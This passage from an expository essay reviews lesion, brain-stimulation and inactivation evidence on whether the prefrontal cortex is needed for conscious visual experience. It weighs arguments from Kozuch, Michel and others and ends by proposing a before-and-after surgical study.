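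Boly's team report that direct electrical stimulation of the back of the cortex during surgery often produces specific experiences, such as flashes of light or sensations of touch, while stimulating most of the frontal cortex does not. Exceptions include intrusive thoughts after stimulation of the cingulate cortex. Michel replies that people may not notice when stimulation takes something away. The patient whose line bisection shifted during surgery would probably have mentioned nothing if he hadn't been asked to mark lines.

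Researchers can also inactivate brain tissue with drugs, mostly in animals. Odegaard's team cite a rat experiment in which inactivating the underside of the prefrontal cortex disturbed the animals' confidence in their choices between smells but not the choices themselves. In monkeys, inactivating prefrontal cortex impaired judgements about their own memory. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019) used permanent lesions in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, and found that monkeys need the upper dorsolateral part of the prefrontal cortex for such judgements, but not the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes.

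The monkey results seem to conflict with Fleming's, since his patients judged their memories normally. Odegaard's team suggest that the patients may have lost this ability at first and then recovered it. The results may also differ because different prefrontal areas were involved, since Fleming's patients had mainly anterior damage.

Experiments with anaesthetics concern consciousness as a whole. In 2018 Pal and colleagues woke anaesthetised rats by delivering a drug to the prefrontal cortex, but the same drug did not wake them when delivered to either of two parietal areas. According to *Inactivation of Prefrontal Cortex Delays Emergence From Sevoflurane Anesthesia*, inactivating the prefrontal cortex also made rats slower to wake, while inactivating the parietal cortex did not. These experiments are good evidence that the prefrontal cortex helps to control wakefulness. But it could be an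 enabling factor, like the brainstem, without contributing to what a waking animal sees.

### Confidence and experience

Odegaard's team argue that consciously experiencing an object probably requires at least some sense that something is there. If so, damage that removes all sense of certainty would also remove the experience. They do not claim that confidence and experience are the same thing.

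Fleming's patients were far from that point. On average they were about as confident as healthy people, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether their answers were right. The dots were bright white on a black background and stayed on the screen for 0.7 seconds, so everyone could presumably see them. The difficulty was in comparing their numbers. Two people can see the same dots equally well even if one is better at sensing when they have got a close judgement wrong. Fleming and colleagues say that they did not design the study to investigate visibility or conscious access, which probably differ from confidence.

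The experiments with masks are more relevant because the participants rated what they saw. But a stricter criterion for calling something "seen" or "clear" would also lower the ratings. It would not make people less accurate, though, and Del Cul's patients were slightly less accurate. This suggests the signal itself was weaker, which could happen if the prefrontal cortex normally strengthens activity in visual areas, as Barceló's results suggest. The prefrontal cortex would then contribute to some experiences without being necessary for experience in general.

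### The deficits a theory should predict

Kozuch argues that even if these results show a loss of experience, it is not the kind of loss a higher-order theory predicts. In *A Legion of Lesions* he reasons that if damage destroyed some of a person's higher-order representations, the person would have gaps in their experience, resembling blind spots or the selective loss of colour or motion.

These gaps would probably be scattered, because most of the prefrontal cortex does not map the visual field and it has no separate regions for colour and motion. Its nerve cells also take part in many representations at once, so the gaps would probably shift from moment to moment. Kozuch thinks that people would notice them even if they affected only a tenth of what they see. Needing another 20 milliseconds to see a letter is a very different kind of deficit.

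He then argues that the prefrontalists' own evidence counts against them. They think the volunteers judged worse after magnetic stimulation because the stimulation impaired higher-order representations. Yet none of the volunteers described gaps opening up all over the visual field. Prefrontalists must either give up that interpretation or explain why such an impairment has so little effect on experience.

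This is a strong argument against theories in which every conscious detail needs its own higher-order representation. It is weaker if damage makes the representations less precise without destroying them, since a slightly unreliable judgement about what one sees need not leave a gap in experience. Higher-order theorists also disagree about what the representations do. In some versions of the theory, the representations only select activity in visual areas, and that activity supplies the content of the experience. In others, the representations supply the content, so damage might make people experience the wrong colour instead of no colour. People with that problem should misname colours, and Heath's patients did not.

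Workspace theorists can reply that a redundant network should show small deficits after small lesions. But then their theory makes no clear prediction about most patients, so those patients' good vision is hardly evidence for or against it.

### Whether a patient's report can refute the theory

Michel goes further and argues that spontaneous reports from patients cannot refute the main prefrontal theories even in principle. To refute one, a localist needs a patient who reports an experience while the mechanism the theory requires is impaired. But according to workspace theory, a person who reports seeing red has access to that information, so the access mechanism must be working. According to higher-order theories, the person must be aware of seeing red, so the mechanism for that awareness must be working. On either view, any report of an experience is evidence that the mechanism has survived.

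Michel's argument is right about the mechanism, but it does not protect the claim that the mechanism is in the prefrontal cortex. Suppose an autopsy showed that a woman who had described her visual experiences in detail had no prefrontal cortex. Michel could say that her access mechanism had survived, but it would have to be somewhere else, so the prefrontal cortex would not be necessary. His argument does protect prefrontal theories against evidence from patients with partial damage, and no one has yet documented a patient with complete damage.

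He also suggests that patients may lose experiences without realising it. Among people who lose half their visual field after a stroke, estimates of how many are unaware of the loss range from 19% to 88%. Michel attributes much of this variation to timing, because the 19% figure comes from patients tested after a week and a 62% figure from patients tested after a day. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* (November 2026) reports that patients are generally unaware of a new blind area in the first hours and days but usually come to understand it later.

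*Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, a review from August 2026, links dorsolateral prefrontal damage to poor awareness of one's own cognitive problems. A patient with this damage might therefore lose both some experiences and the ability to notice the loss.

Kozuch thinks that an examiner would discover the problem anyway. Neuropsychologists ask patients to describe their difficulties, copy drawings, arrange blocks and name colours. If patients could not respond to what they did not consciously see, they would fail some of these tests. If they could respond, they would resemble people with blindsight, who are usually surprised by their correct answers.

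Michel's suggestion is plausible for a patient soon after surgery, or for a mild loss that only a careful test would reveal. It is much less plausible for dramatic gaps in vision that last for years. The man who fell on the spike had time to raise two children, and such gaps would have disrupted his daily life.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most relevant new lesion study, *Ischemic lesions to the inferior frontal cortex slow perceptual switching* (Fritsch, Michely and colleagues, 2026), concerns changes in experience. The participants were 23 people who had had a stroke in the territory of the right middle cerebral artery at least six months earlier. In nine of them, the damage included the inferior frontal cortex, the lower outer part of the frontal lobe. All 23 watched moving dots that looked like a rotating sphere. The dots fit both directions of rotation equally well, so people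 see the sphere reverse from time to time although nothing on the screen has changed.

The main analysis compared eight patients who had inferior frontal damage with 13 who did not. On average, those with the damage saw a reversal every 19.3 seconds and the others every 14.1 seconds (p = 0.026). The two groups responded equally quickly and were about equally accurate when the sphere really changed direction, so slower reactions or poor attention to the task are unlikely to explain the difference.

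The evidence is still weak, and Fritsch and colleagues call their findings preliminary. A second statistical test gave a p-value of 0.072, and the average lesion was about nine times larger in the frontal group. Lesion size alone probably does not explain the difference, because larger lesions tended to go with slightly faster reversals. Magnetic stimulation of the same region had already slowed reversals in healthy people, though stimulation there also twitches the jaw muscles, and other studies had produced conflicting results. The stroke and stimulation studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

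Still, the patients with frontal damage rarely found the direction of rotation unclear. The damage seems to have affected how often one experience replaced another, not whether they had an experience. This supports the view that the frontal lobes influence conscious perception, but not the view that it depends on them.

Two other publications from 2025 offer suggestions more than evidence. *The inferior fronto-occipital fasciculus*, a review of a tract that connects the back of the brain with the frontal lobes, reports that stimulating its upper part impairs self-evaluation, and proposes that it may also affect visual awareness. *Static Visual Agnosia Following Awake Resection of a Left Frontal Low-Grade Glioma* describes a patient who had trouble recognising static but not moving images after surgery on a left frontal tumour. The patient also had subtle changes further back, where the temporal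 and occipital lobes meet, which could explain the problem. The clinicians say that a single case cannot support strong claims about the frontal lobes and awareness.

A collaboration between proponents of workspace theory and integrated information theory reported in 2025 that prefrontal activity carried only limited information about some aspects of the images people saw, which was one difficulty for workspace theory. Fritsch and colleagues take the results to mean that frontal areas may matter for some tasks but not be needed when people have little to report. But the volunteers had healthy brains, so recordings of their prefrontal activity cannot show what they would have seen without a prefrontal cortex.

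### Where each argument fails

The localists' argument is weakest on the extent of the damage. Their patients lost large parts of the prefrontal cortex but not all of it, so these cases do not refute the claim that some of it is necessary for conscious perception. The evidence is also limited because the patients with the worst damage are missing from the literature and most of the others had months or years to adapt. The argument is much stronger against theories that predict obvious gaps in vision after damage like that of Heath's patients, who lost tissue on both sides and had their vision tested before and after surgery.

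The prefrontalists' argument is weakest on measurement. They have shown that prefrontal damage and stimulation can change how people rate what they see and how well they judge their own accuracy, but not that anyone lost visual experience as a whole. Those who hold that the prefrontal cortex is necessary for seeing should also predict more clearly how much of it a person can lose before their vision is impaired, and what they would then fail to see.

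A better test would compare patients before and after losing frontal tissue, which surgeons still remove to treat tumours and epilepsy. Researchers could measure masking thresholds, visibility ratings and confidence before the operation, within days of it and a year later. If patients rated visibility and confidence on the same trials, researchers could see whether the two decline together. The study could detect losses too subtle for an eye chart, though surgery on one frontal lobe would leave the other intact.
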